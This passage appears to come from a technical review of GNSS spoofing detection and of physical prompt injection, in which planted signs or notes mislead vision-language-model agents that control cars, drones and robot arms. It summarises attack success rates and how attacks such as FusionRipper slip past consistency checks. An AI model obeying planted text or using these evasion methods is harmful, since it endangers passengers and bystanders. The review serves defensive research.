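Detection was much weaker on real phones than in simulation. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, tested a revised version both in simulation and at Jammertest, a Norwegian event with real jamming and spoofing. They mounted four models of Android phone in a car and counted a reading as false if it was more than 10 metres off. At false-alarm rates of 5–15%, network positions alone detected 81–96% of false readings in simulation but only 36–54% on the phones. Motion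 sensors added up to 32% on the phones, compared with up to 7% in simulation.

The main reason for the gap is that the network positions were worse in the field. A simpler method that used only network signals was off by an average of 6 metres in the simulation and 545 metres in the field. The field test was around a village with few transmitters, and the phones typically got a network position only every three to ten seconds. Results would probably be better in a city, but the simulated figures look optimistic for any phone. Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates, 5% of readings, is high for a warning system.

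Both studies assume that the attacker leaves the networks alone. *Guardian* gives two reasons to doubt that this is enough. During the GNSS attacks at Jammertest, the timing of cellular base stations and the crowdsourced databases of transmitter positions both failed, although nobody was specifically falsifying network positions. Errors that were normally below 200 metres rose to mostly between 600 and 700 metres. Phones help to build these databases by reporting their GNSS position and the transmitters they can receive, so a false position can enter the database that should expose it, which is a common cause of error.

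One attacker can also falsify both sources. In a laboratory test, Liu and Papadimitratos made the GNSS and network positions agree on a false location. The location services accepted the Wi-Fi data because they did not verify where it came from.

They responded by comparing many small groups of transmitters instead of treating each network as one source. An attacker can rarely block every genuine signal, so some groups should still give the true position. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this method detected 86–90% of false readings in the Jammertest data. This range is not directly comparable with the earlier 36–54%, because this study counted only errors above 30 metres, which are easier to detect. The result does show that a system can still use sources an attacker can reach, if the attacker cannot reach all of them.

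### Maps as priors

Sensors report something about the present, such as a wheel's speed or the distance to a wall. A map is a prior and only limits where the vehicle could be. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(x | z) ∝ p(z | x)·p(x)

The prior p(x) is the probability the map gives to position x, and p(z | x) is the probability of the reading z at that position. Their product, after scaling, is the probability of x given the reading. A simple road map sets p(x) to zero off the road and to one constant value on it. It can rule out a position in a river, but it can't help choose between two streets, which have the same prior. In their simulated attacks, Aldeen and colleagues kept the false routes on real roads because a map would easily have exposed any that left them.

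An HD map is far more useful with a laser scanner. The scan shows the shapes around the car now, and the map shows where such shapes exist, so comparing them can reveal that a reported position is in the wrong lane, even if it is on the road. However, the check is less independent if the matching software only searches near the position that GNSS reports.

A stored map has one clear advantage over a network position because someone who broadcasts false signals today cannot change a survey made last month. But after roadworks, an out-of-date map may contradict a correct position and cause a false alarm, and its stored signs may be wrong too.

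### Comparing manoeuvres instead of coordinates

Aldeen and colleagues use a camera and motion sensors to check the car's manoeuvre rather than its exact position. A vision-language model receives up to twelve camera frames covering four seconds and a sentence giving the changes in speed, forward acceleration and rate of turn. It then classifies the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped.

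Ordinary software infers the manoeuvre from GNSS by following the reported position on a road map, treating a change of road segment as a turn, and taking the turn's direction from the change in bearing. For each turn, the system compares this manoeuvre with the model's answers for the last eight frames and raises an alarm unless at least four match. To check whether the car is moving, it first compares the speed from GNSS with the speed from the wheels, and calls the model only if the two keep differing.

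The system compares meanings as well as numbers. The chi-squared test sets its threshold from the expected size of a residual in metres. "Left" and "right" have no such distance between them, so the system counts votes instead. Comparing words makes the check less sensitive to small calibration errors but discards information. For example, a car is still "going straight" when its reported position has shifted onto a parallel street.

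Aldeen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models on about 1,000 overlapping clips from drives in Tokyo. They taught the models to interpret first the images, then the sensor readings, and finally both together. They then tested the models in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with a different camera and with traffic on the other side of the road.

Before fine-tuning, the models named the right manoeuvre 23–32% of the time, about as often as random guessing among four options. The abstract gives these figures as F1 scores, but the results list them as accuracy, with F1 scores of 21–25%. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.) After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 95% and F1 to 94–95%. Without the video, accuracy was 82–86%, so the camera added roughly ten percentage points.

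These scores measure how well the models recognise manoeuvres, not how well the system detects spoofing. For that, Aldeen and colleagues altered the GNSS positions in the recorded drives to simulate three attacks:

| Simulated attack | Cases | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS shows a turn in the wrong direction | 10 turns | 10 with both models |
| GNSS shows movement while the car is stopped | 20 clips | 20 with both models |
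| GNSS shows a stop while the car is moving | 60 clips | 56 with one model, 53 with the other |

The system detected all ten false turns, but a system that misses one in four could plausibly do the same in a sample this small. The study also reports no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how often the system would interrupt an ordinary drive.

A simpler check might have worked as well on these attacks. A gyroscope can distinguish a left turn from a right one, and wheel speed shows whether a car is moving. While choosing which sensor readings to use, Aldeen and colleagues trained a small network on motion data alone, and it recognised manoeuvres with an F1 score of 96%. They did not test it against the simulated attacks, so it is unclear how much the vision-language model adds to detection. Each call to the vision-language model took about half a second and used 14–16 gigabytes of memory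 on a server. Calling it only when the motion readings changed cut the average time to about 70 milliseconds per clip but did not reduce the memory needed.

The study excludes attacks that shift the position without changing the apparent manoeuvre, such as a slow drift, and attacks that falsify camera or motion-sensor data to agree with GNSS. Because the simulation changed coordinates rather than radio signals, it did not test how a real receiver would respond. The paper nevertheless claims in its conclusion that an attack on GNSS and the camera together would fail, citing other research on how well vision-language models resist visual attacks. No experiment tests this claim, and the design assumes that the attacker cannot influence the camera.

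## When the sources agree and the position is still false

A consistency check rejects a position only when the position contradicts the references. The Kalman filter's test, for example, compares a reading with the filter's prediction, not with the true position, so it limits the error only while the prediction is right.

Researchers have got false positions past such checks at moments when the test was lenient, and in cities where a false route matched the references as well as the true one. A false position can also change so slowly that the prediction follows it. Checks on signs can fail in the same kinds of ways.

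### When the filter is uncertain

Shen and colleagues studied the positioning software in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which was already running in robotaxis. The software combines satellite positions, inertial sensors and laser scans matched to an HD map, and its usual error is about 5 centimetres. The researchers' attack, FusionRipper, falsifies only the satellite signal to move the car sideways. If the false signal makes the software place the car too far to the right, the car steers left to correct. A shift of 90 centimetres can take a car off a local road, and 2.4 metres can put it in the oncoming lane.

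The first search for the most damaging false positions used ten-second stretches of a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California. In 71% of these trials the estimate moved by less than 50 centimetres, so combining sources usually helped. The outlier test limited the effect of the first false reading to 6 centimetres, and about five laser positions arrived before the next satellite reading and corrected the estimate. On artificial data without sensor noise, the estimate never moved by more than 8 centimetres.

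In 14% of the trials on the real recording, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues traced this mainly to high uncertainty in the filter's own estimate and in the laser matching. As in the earlier tunnel example, the filter gives each new reading more influence when its own estimate is uncertain. If the laser matching is uncertain too, most of that influence goes to the satellite position.

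The outlier test can make this worse because it compares each source with the filter's own estimate. Once false readings have pulled that estimate a distance D from the truth, a correct laser position produces a residual of about D. If D is larger than the test allows, the filter rejects the laser position as an outlier, even though it could correct the estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

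An attacker outside the car cannot observe or control the filter's uncertainty, but suitable moments for the attack came up often. Shen and colleagues used six recordings from real roads, one from Apollo and five from a dataset by the Korean university KAIST. When the attack could last two minutes, it reached the off-road distance in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and the oncoming-lane distance in at least 91.3%. A cruder attack using random false positions worked much less well. On the Apollo recording, it reached the off-road distance in only 3.7% of attempts and the oncoming-lane distance in 0.2%.

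The high figures are for the best attack settings on each recording, chosen with hindsight. With settings chosen on other recordings, average success fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. However, the Korean recordings lacked the map that laser matching needs, so Shen and colleagues assumed perfect laser positions there, which made the attack harder. They did not attack a real car because of the cost and the legal limits on sending false satellite signals. Apollo's was the only production-grade system of this kind publicly available, and other companies' systems may behave differently.

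*Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation Against GPS* describes another attack that passed the chi-squared test and took a vehicle off the road. It proposes using a neural network to detect the attack, then taking the vehicle's sideways position from a camera and a map.

### Lane markings as an added reference

FusionRipper works by moving a car out of its lane, and a camera can see the lane. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built a defence on this, called LD³. It works out the car's distance from the centre of the lane twice, once from the estimated position and the map and once from the lane markings in the camera image. It then adds up the disagreement:

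Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + |Dᵢ(map) − Dᵢ(camera)| − b)

The D terms are the two distances, and b is how much they can normally disagree. When the distances agree to within b, the total C falls or stays at zero. When C exceeds a threshold, LD³ raises an alarm.

Lane markings are a useful reference because the positioning software hardly uses them. Shen and colleagues tested two laser-matching programs and found that lane markings had little effect on the programs' results. LD³ switches off at intersections because they have no markings, but the attacker cannot choose where the filter will become uncertain. Of 1,813 attack attempts in the recordings, only 15 reached their goal in a place without markings.

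LD³ detected all 562 attacks in the main test before any of them had moved the car onto a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. However, Shen and colleagues chose its settings on the same recordings, in which normal disagreement always stayed below 0.6 metres, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence for other roads. LD³ also detected every attack and raised no false alarms in their own recording of a 25-kilometre night drive, which is better evidence. In both tests, they calculated how the attack would have changed the camera's view instead of filming a real attack.

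A detector for drones and small robots, adapted for comparison, did only slightly better than random guessing. It predicts a vehicle's movement from its control commands. On a winding route, its predictions of the car's motion were off by more than a metre on average after one second, and an error of half a metre is enough to leave a narrow lane.

After LD³ detects an attack, the car brakes but still has to steer until it stops. On one motorway recording, detected attacks still succeeded in more than 75% of cases when the car kept steering by the false position. The full version of LD³ therefore steers by a mixture of the two sources, giving less weight to whichever shows the larger deviation from the lane centre. With this method, the car always stopped inside its lane.

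A test on a vehicle-sized platform in a car park gave similar results at up to 14 km/h. With LD³, the platform stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre, whereas without it the platform drifted more than 2 metres before the researchers stopped it by remote control. The lane position came from the map and the unaltered location rather than a camera, so the test evaluated braking and steering but not lane detection.

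Unlike most defences in this field, LD³ was also evaluated against an attacker who knew about it. Shen and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knew the detector's settings and had exact control over the false position could move the car up to 0.7 metres without triggering an alarm, which brings it about to the edge of its lane. If the attacker also knew where the camera would misjudge the lane by an average amount, the maximum rose to between 0.82 and 0.99 metres. With a rare, large misjudgement, it reached 1.29 metres.

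They count this as a success because it is one centimetre below 1.3 metres, their threshold for leaving a local road. The 2020 study used a threshold of 90 centimetres, for narrower lanes. The assumptions about the attacker are deliberately extreme, so the calculation does show that LD³ limits the damage, but on a narrow street the limit may be too loose to keep the car in its lane.

Shen and colleagues also simulated a published attack on the camera's lane detection while the satellite signal was genuine. The car deviated by 8 centimetres on average and never touched a lane line. They did not test an attack on both sources at once, which they acknowledge could evade LD³. They argue that the known attacks on lane detection need preparation at a particular place, while nobody can predict where the filter will become uncertain. This argument is convincing for FusionRipper, but it would not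 apply to an attack that did not depend on the filter's uncertainty.

### Routes that look alike to the sensors

Inertial sensors measure how a vehicle moves, but a vehicle can make the same movements in many places. *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* (Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir, 2018) examines what this means for a company tracking its vehicles when the attacker is inside one, for example as the driver of a truck with valuable cargo. The tamper-proof tracking device reports both satellite positions and inertial readings, and the company checks that they agree.

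Suppose the vehicle drives route R while the false satellite signal shows route F. After the sensors have recorded the movements m, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two routes:

p(F | m) / p(R | m) = [p(m | F) / p(m | R)] · [p(F) / p(R)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the routes explain the movements, and the second compares their prior probabilities. The first is close to one if the routes have similar turns and distances, and the second is close to one if both are ordinary routes on real roads. When both ratios are close to one, the sensors and the map give no reason to prefer the true route. The satellite position could otherwise distinguish the routes, but it is false.

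Cheap sensors increase the number of routes that match. Narain and colleagues used data from about 140 drives in and near Boston with four models of phone. The distances they calculated from the accelerometers ranged from a tenth to five times the true distance. The gyroscopes measured most turns to within a few degrees. A check based on these phones can therefore recognise a sequence of turns but can measure the distances between them only very roughly. A compass adds the direction of travel, but Narain and colleagues showed that someone with access to the device can falsify that too.

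They simulated 1,000 trips in each of ten cities in North America, Europe and Asia. On at least 10% of the trips in every city, the vehicle could end up as far as 30 kilometres from its assigned destination without triggering an alarm. They also measured how much of the surrounding area the attacker could reach, counting any land within 100 metres of a possible end point. The share was 60–80% for some trips in Chicago and Manhattan, which have grid streets, and about 20% in London, Frankfurt and Atlanta, which have less regular streets. It fell on longer trips, which are more likely to include a stretch of road with no close match.

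Most of these results come from simulation, but the 2019 version of the paper by Narain and colleagues adds ten real drives. The false signal adapted to traffic and red lights as the car moved, and the receiver never lost its satellite lock. The car could end up more than 2 kilometres from where it appeared to be, which was about the average for that city.

Better sensors are one defence. When Narain and colleagues repeated the simulation for Chicago and San Francisco with smaller sensor errors, far fewer trips allowed a diversion of more than 5 kilometres. But sensors that accurate are aviation or military grade, cost thousands of dollars and use too much power for most tracking devices.

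Their other proposal needs no new equipment. The company assigns each vehicle the route whose turns and curves are rarest in that city, so that few other routes resemble it. In a preliminary simulation for the same two cities, this also greatly reduced the number of places the attacker could reach. The method does not depend on secrecy, since the search for matching routes starts from the assigned route. The company can also run that search in advance to learn where a diverted vehicle might go. The method would suit a cash transport on a planned route better than a taxi, and it is less useful in a city where nearly all streets are straight and meet at right angles.

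### Directions that fit the road ahead

A driver using a navigation app also checks its directions against the road. If the app shows a left turn where there is none, the driver will suspect a fault. Early spoofing attacks on navigation apps set positions at random and often produced such impossible directions.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, showed that a small shift in a car's GPS position can misdirect the driver without contradicting the view through the windscreen. The false route has the same shape as real roads near the car, so the driver can follow every instruction but ends up somewhere else. As in the tracking example, the false route agrees with the evidence available to whoever is checking.

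Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on 600 recorded taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston and in real drives with their own car. They then put people in a driving simulator in the United States and China without telling them the study's purpose, and 95% followed the directions to the wrong destination without recognising the attack. Drivers in a simulator have less at stake and may not know the streets, so the share would probably be lower among people driving in their own city. People who know a city well also need directions less.

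The driver in this case could have discovered the deception, because street names and landmarks would not have matched the map on the screen. According to *How to spoof someone's GPS navigation to send them the wrong way* (2018), an article from the computer security company Sophos, the researchers saw most promise in having software make that comparison, using a camera to check landmarks against the map. This would add information about the particular place, which the shape of a road does not provide. However, the researchers were proposing this for future systems and had not tested it against an attacker who expected it.

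### Changes too slow for a single test

A drifting false position can pass every individual test, as the earlier filter example showed for a small constant error. How well slowness hides the attack depends on what the check compares. Suppose the false position moves away from the true one at a speed v. A check that compares the movement between two readings, Δt apart, finds a difference of

v·Δt

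each time, however long the attack has lasted. A check that compares the position itself with a fixed reference, such as a map, finds a difference of

v·t

which keeps growing with the time t since the attack began. LD³ makes the second kind of comparison, so an attacker gains little by going slowly. A vehicle without such a reference has to detect the drift from many small differences in movement.

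Two detectors from 2026 attempt this. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, compare the movement between satellite positions with the movement that the car's own sensors imply. They score the difference rₜ much as the chi-squared test does, subtract what is normal, and keep a running total:

qₜ = rₜᵀ·Σₜ⁻¹·rₜ − μ − κ

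aₜ = max(0, ρ·aₜ₋₁ + qₜ)

Σₜ is the expected variance of the difference, μ is the median score in normal driving and κ is an extra margin. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old total aₜ₋₁ the detector keeps. If every reading exceeds the normal level by 0.5, the total reaches 10 after 20 readings with ρ = 1, but with ρ = 0.9 it levels off at 5. Discounting old readings keeps past noise from causing an alarm, but it limits how far a weak signal can accumulate. A neural network combines this total with the current difference and its rate of change to estimate the probability of spoofing. The detector raises an alarm only when this probability stays high for several readings.

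*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a detector with a shorter memory, which uses the last ten readings and starts afresh each time. It tracks the size of the difference, how fast it changes, and whether that change is speeding up.

Both use driving data released with *GPS-IDS* (2024), an earlier detector that combines a simplified physical model of the car with machine learning. The data contain normal and spoofed drives in three sets. The largest has about 62,000 readings, a quarter of them spoofed, and was used for training and for a first test on held-out drives. The second has about 6,900 readings from another location, where trees partly blocked the sky. The smallest is a single drive of 636 readings with two attacks. The table gives the results per reading.

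| Test | Detector | F1 score | Normal readings flagged | Spoofed readings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out drives | Running total | 0.914 | 0.3% | 15.2% |
| Held-out drives | Last ten readings | 0.954 | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Another location | Running total | 0.957 | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Another location | Last ten readings | 0.837 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| Single drive | Running total | 0.873 | 12.7% | 17.0% |
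| Single drive | Last ten readings | 0.978 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The two studies divided the largest set differently, so their scores on the held-out drives are not strictly comparable. The other location is a more informative test because neither detector was trained on data from there. At that location, the ten-reading detector caught almost every spoofed reading but also flagged one in eight normal readings, which would make it unusable as a driver warning. Three of the four standard neural networks Sabir and colleagues compared it with raised fewer false alarms there. The running-total detector raised far fewer false alarms than the ten-reading detector but missed one of the four attacks completely.

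The detectors also differ in speed. On the single drive, the ten-reading detector first flagged each attack within four readings of its start, if one high reading counts as a detection, but some normal readings were high too. The running-total detector required confirmation and took 16 seconds to detect one attack and 54 to detect the other, with two false alarms. An existing Kalman filter detector took 22 and 29 seconds on the same drive and raised no false alarms. Two attacks are too few to rank the methods, but these results give no reason to think the newer one is better.

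The best evidence for adding up small disagreements comes from Sabir and colleagues, who retrained the detector without the running total. On the held-out drives, the share of spoofed readings it caught fell from 85% to 12%. It missed half the attacks and took an average of 166 seconds to detect the rest, up from 3.5 seconds. At the other location the loss was much smaller, with the F1 score falling from 0.957 to 0.898.

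The attacks in these data predate both detectors, so nobody could have designed them to evade either one. Both studies also assume that the attacker does not tamper with the car's motion sensors. The formula for the running total implies that a drift slow enough to keep every score below μ + κ would go undetected, because it would never add to the total.

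## How a sign's command differs from a position reading

A navigation check subtracts one position from another and gets a distance in metres. An agent that reads an order on a sign has no obvious second value to subtract. So far, researchers have mostly shown false orders to agents without a check and counted how often they obey.

### Experiments with planted signs

Burbano and colleagues tested three agents in CHAI, a study they presented at a 2026 conference on secure machine learning. One controls a drone in an emergency and must choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one. DriveLM, a driving agent, takes images from six cameras, answers a series of questions about the scene and picks an action such as braking or turning left. CloudTrack helps a drone find a target, in this case a police patrol car. A detector picks out the cars in view, and a vision-language model decides which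 one fits the operator's description.

Each agent ran on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model that can run on a vehicle's own hardware. The attacker knew the agent's task, could query the model beforehand and could place text in the camera's view, but could not access the vehicle or its software.

The attack success rate is the share of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. On the images used to prepare the signs, it was 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing with GPT-4o. For tracking, the paper's results table lists 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. The paper's introduction gives different figures for landing (68.1%) and tracking (up to 95.5%). The next table gives the results on images that were not used to prepare the signs, which is the fairer test.

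| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, planted sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, planted sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The "no sign" columns show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer without a planted sign. InternVL did so on a third of the driving images, and the sign raised that by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over better to new images with GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, a model that reads real signs more reliably could also be easier to mislead, unless its developers train it to resist. The whole collection has only a little over a hundred images, so differences of a few points mean little.

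Tests with the small robotic car in the university corridor gave similar results. Without a planted sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's preferred command about 4% of the time. The rate rose to 87.8% when the sign was on another vehicle and 92.5% when it was nearby. With InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% when the sign was on another vehicle and 42% when it was nearby.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When a sign marked the debris-covered roof as safe, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

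In these tests, the models' explanations included information that should have counted against the signs, although a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In the corridor, GPT-4o noted that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but then took the sign as a suggestion that moving forward was safe. In the simulated flight, the model noted that the clear roof looked empty, but chose the other roof because it had a clear indication of safety. In both cases, nothing made the model give the contrary information more weight than the sign's words.

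Success rates vary widely between studies. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace with a paper note on the table and asked three models to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Over 5,670 trials, some with a harmless note as a control, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. All three models saw the same set of notes, which probably explains part of the gap between these rates and CHAI's.

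Attacks succeeded more often when the operator's command spelled out the whole sorting rule instead of just naming a basket. The success rate rose from 21% to 41% with Gemini and from 19% to 32% with GPT-4o. The models mentioned the note in their explanations in 99.9% of the successful attacks. This is mildly encouraging for building a check, because a system can only compare a sign with something else if it can identify which sign influenced the decision.

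Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who did not know what the user had asked the model to do. Their planted text still succeeded up to 98% of the time across ten models, and more than 80% of the time on a real ground vehicle with a camera. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, put written instructions in simulated rooms and got all six models they tested to take harmful actions. Planted text could also make the agents abandon legitimate tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents that do not "think twice" about instructions in their surroundings. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several more such attacks, most tested only in simulation.

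Text can mislead a model without containing a command. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading words in the scene cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. The misleading text does not have to be in the scene. *RIPA* (2026) fed false summaries of laser-scanner readings to robots controlled by language models. The attack succeeded every time, even when the summary was physically inconsistent with the robot's surroundings. *RIPA* takes this as a sign that current controllers of this kind do not check their sensors against one another or against earlier readings, although navigation systems have done so for decades.

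These experiments used old models. GPT-4o, which three of the studies used, came out in 2024 and is several generations behind the GPT-6 Astra that drove the Corolla around the cones. The CHAI experiments also used general-purpose models with no extra training for driving or flying. Newer models may well resist more often, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen3-VL, which came out more than a year after GPT-4o, was much harder to mislead in the sorting task. But in Li and colleagues' simulated rooms, attacks succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-VL and 59% against GPT-4o. The success rates in these experiments are good evidence that the weakness exists, but a poor guide to how often an agent built in late 2026 would obey a planted sign.

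### The argument from navigation

Navigation engineers have had some success in detecting false positions without making the receiver itself any harder to deceive. The argument that the same approach could work for signs has four premises:

1. A command implies something about the world that another source can confirm or deny.
2. Such a source exists and is independent of whoever made the sign.
3. Honest disagreement between genuine signs and that source is rare enough, or regular enough, to set a threshold.
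4. An attacker cannot easily make the source agree with a false sign.

If all four are true, a system can compare each sign with the source, raise an alarm when they disagree, and estimate how often the alarm will be wrong.

Each of the last three premises can fail in navigation. Wi-Fi databases can take in false GNSS positions (premise 2), FusionRipper relied on moments when the filter tolerated large errors (premise 3), and some false routes matched the inertial readings (premise 4).

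None of these failures affects the first premise, because a change of position always implies a movement that other sensors can measure, whoever sent the signal. It is less clear what the check would test when the input is a sign.

### What a sign implies

A traffic sign normally states a rule rather than a measurement. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) defines driving rules for 34 signs, each with a program that monitors a simulated car and records violations. The program for a speed limit sign, for example, checks whether the car slows to the posted limit. Because all the signs in the simulator are genuine, the programs test whether the car obeys a sign without testing the sign against the world.

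The benchmark also shows that official signs have a small and fairly stable vocabulary. On average, 92% of the 34 signs had an equivalent in the other countries that follow the same international convention. An engineer could therefore write down in advance what each sign implies about the road. Smirnova and colleagues left out signs that only warn or inform, because their meaning depends more on context; words on cardboard can mean anything. The first premise is most plausible for standard signs and needs a case-by-case argument for the rest.

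A "road closed" sign is a fairly good case. It is literally a prohibition, but people put up genuine ones for a reason, so it implies that some authority has closed the road. There may be a record of the closure, barriers across the lane, or no traffic beyond the sign. But a closed road need not look blocked. A council might close a bridge because an inspector found a crack in it, and a camera would then show an empty, intact road. A check that looked only for physical obstacles would count this genuine sign as false.

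Road workers often control traffic with a hand-held sign that they turn between "stop" and "slow". Roadworks, cones and waiting vehicles are easy to check for, and they can confirm that somebody should be directing traffic there. Other sources often cannot verify that the order itself is right, because it changes from minute to minute and no stored record could confirm which side of the sign should be showing. The best evidence is whether vehicles are coming the other way, and the worker may be able to see that traffic when the car cannot. In their conference slides, Burbano and colleagues list signs that change as one of the difficulties for any defence.

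Suppose a furniture shop's advertisement reads "turn right", and the shop really is down the next street on the right. A car that compared the sign with a map would find no disagreement. But the words are addressed to customers, so it would be a mistake for the car to turn unless its passenger wants to visit the shop. A robot in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) made a similar mistake when it refused a task because of the words on a nearby artwork. Consistency with the facts is therefore not enough to justify obeying a sign.

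The rooftop marked safe to land fits the first premise best, because "safe to land" is a factual claim and only indirectly an instruction. It implies that the surface is clear, level and strong enough for the drone. A camera can show that a roof is not clear, and in the simulated flight the debris was visible, but it cannot show whether the roof would bear the drone's weight. The attacker placed the sign but did not control everything else in the image, so the rest was still useful as a reference. The drone lacked a separate judgement of the surface, made without the sign's words, that could overrule the model.

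The same sign can also imply different things for different vehicles, whereas a GNSS position means the same thing for any receiver. A closed road matters to a car but not to a drone flying over it, and a rooftop that is safe for a two-kilogram drone may not be safe for a fifty-kilogram one. To check signs, an engineer would have to work out what each kind of sign implies for each kind of vehicle.

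### Why a command has no error model

Navigation engineers can set a threshold because they have an error model, which describes how large the errors in genuine readings usually are.

There is no such model for "road closed". If the map shows the road as open, the difference between the two is not a quantity, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is larger than usual. The check has only a yes-or-no answer, so what matters is how often each answer turns up. Let h be the share of genuine signs that the source contradicts, and m the share of planted signs that it fails to contradict. Then

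false-alarm rate = h

missed-detection rate = m

A single yes-or-no comparison has no threshold to adjust. If the map is missing 5% of genuine closure signs, those signs will raise false alarms, and a designer can lower that rate only by finding a better map.

Adding sources gives the designer something to adjust. Suppose three sources each contradict 5% of genuine signs, and the system raises an alarm only when all three contradict the sign. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate is

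0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one genuine sign in 8,000. The cost is that a planted sign escapes if even one source fails to contradict it. If each source misses 10% of planted signs, the combined check misses 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Requiring only two of the three to disagree would catch more planted signs and raise more false alarms, much as lowering the threshold does in a Kalman filter.

Those errors are probably not independent, though. When a water main bursts at eight in the morning and a crew closes the street, the stored map, the register of planned roadworks and the record of yesterday's traffic will all show it as open, because all three predate the closure. All three then contradict a genuine sign, so the real false-alarm rate may be closer to 5% than to one in 8,000. Sudden closures are also when temporary signs matter most.

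Both h and m are hard to measure, unlike a receiver's error, which a manufacturer can test on a bench and the receiver can estimate from its incoming signals. The value of h depends on the city, the season and the date of the last map update, so somebody has to go out and count. The missed-detection rate, m, is even harder to measure because nobody has a record of real planted signs, and attackers who learn which source the system uses will choose signs that agree with it.

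Discarding a suspect reading is a reasonable default for positions, because the filter soon gets another one. It is dangerous for signs, because a car that ignores a genuine "road closed" sign may not see a second one before it reaches the hazard. The car could instead slow down or ask a remote operator for help, but then an attacker who only wanted to stop the car would have succeeded.

### Signatures on signals and messages

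Authentication avoids many of these difficulties because it verifies who sent a message, regardless of the content, whereas a consistency check tests whether the content fits with other evidence. A message can pass one test and fail the other. If a road authority forgets to withdraw a warning after the work is finished, the warning still has a valid signature. If a stranger holds up a piece of cardboard to warn drivers about a collapsed bridge, the warning is true although nobody can authenticate it.

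Galileo's OSNMA service helps receivers authenticate satellite navigation data by adding a digital signature to the open signal that most devices already receive. EUSPA, the EU agency that runs it, declared it operational on 24 July 2025. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* describes it as the first such service in an open satellite signal with global coverage. To use it, receivers need suitable software and a set of public keys. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (the device that records driving hours) with this function. One chipmaker has also built it into hardware for wearables and asset trackers.

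The service lets a receiver identify navigation data that did not come from Galileo, but it does not prevent spoofing or jamming. The signature covers the navigation data but not the receiver's measurement of when the signal arrived. A second service will authenticate the ranging signal, which receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that internal tests began in December 2025 and that nearly all Galileo satellites should carry the encrypted signal by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the centre still described this second service as a future development, along with plans to authenticate GPS navigation data.

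Road authorities have also begun to digitally sign messages. In Europe, vehicles and roadside units exchange short radio messages about hazards and roadworks under a set of standards called C-ITS (cooperative intelligent transport systems). According to CEDR, the association of European road directors, the EU's credential management system makes these messages trustworthy. ISO/TC 204's *EU CCMS Security Policy* explains that certificates establish that a message is authentic, and a central list defines which authorities may take part. Vehicles use short-lived pseudonyms for routine messages to protect their owners' privacy.

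Coverage is substantial on major roads and thin elsewhere. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, cites a European Commission figure of about 32,700 km of the main trans-European network. C-Roads' *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025) counts about 3,000 roadside units and 2.5 million equipped vehicles, roughly 1% of the EU's cars. Germany has put 1,000 units on the mobile barriers used around motorway roadworks, according to Highways News' *German highways safer thanks to construction site warnings*. The National Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse (2025), an American body, reports that the units serve 8,600 km of highway. A message from one of these barriers would be a useful second source for a car that has read a roadworks sign.

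Even in places with such a system, some messages are unsigned. Traficom (2024) reports that in a Finnish pilot, short-range messages between roadside units and vehicles used EU certificates, but the tests of long-range messages did not include signing. North America is further behind. 5GAA, an industry association for connected vehicles, found no common certificate policy for direct vehicle messages in the United States or Canada and considered this an obstacle to adoption (*Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments*, 2025).

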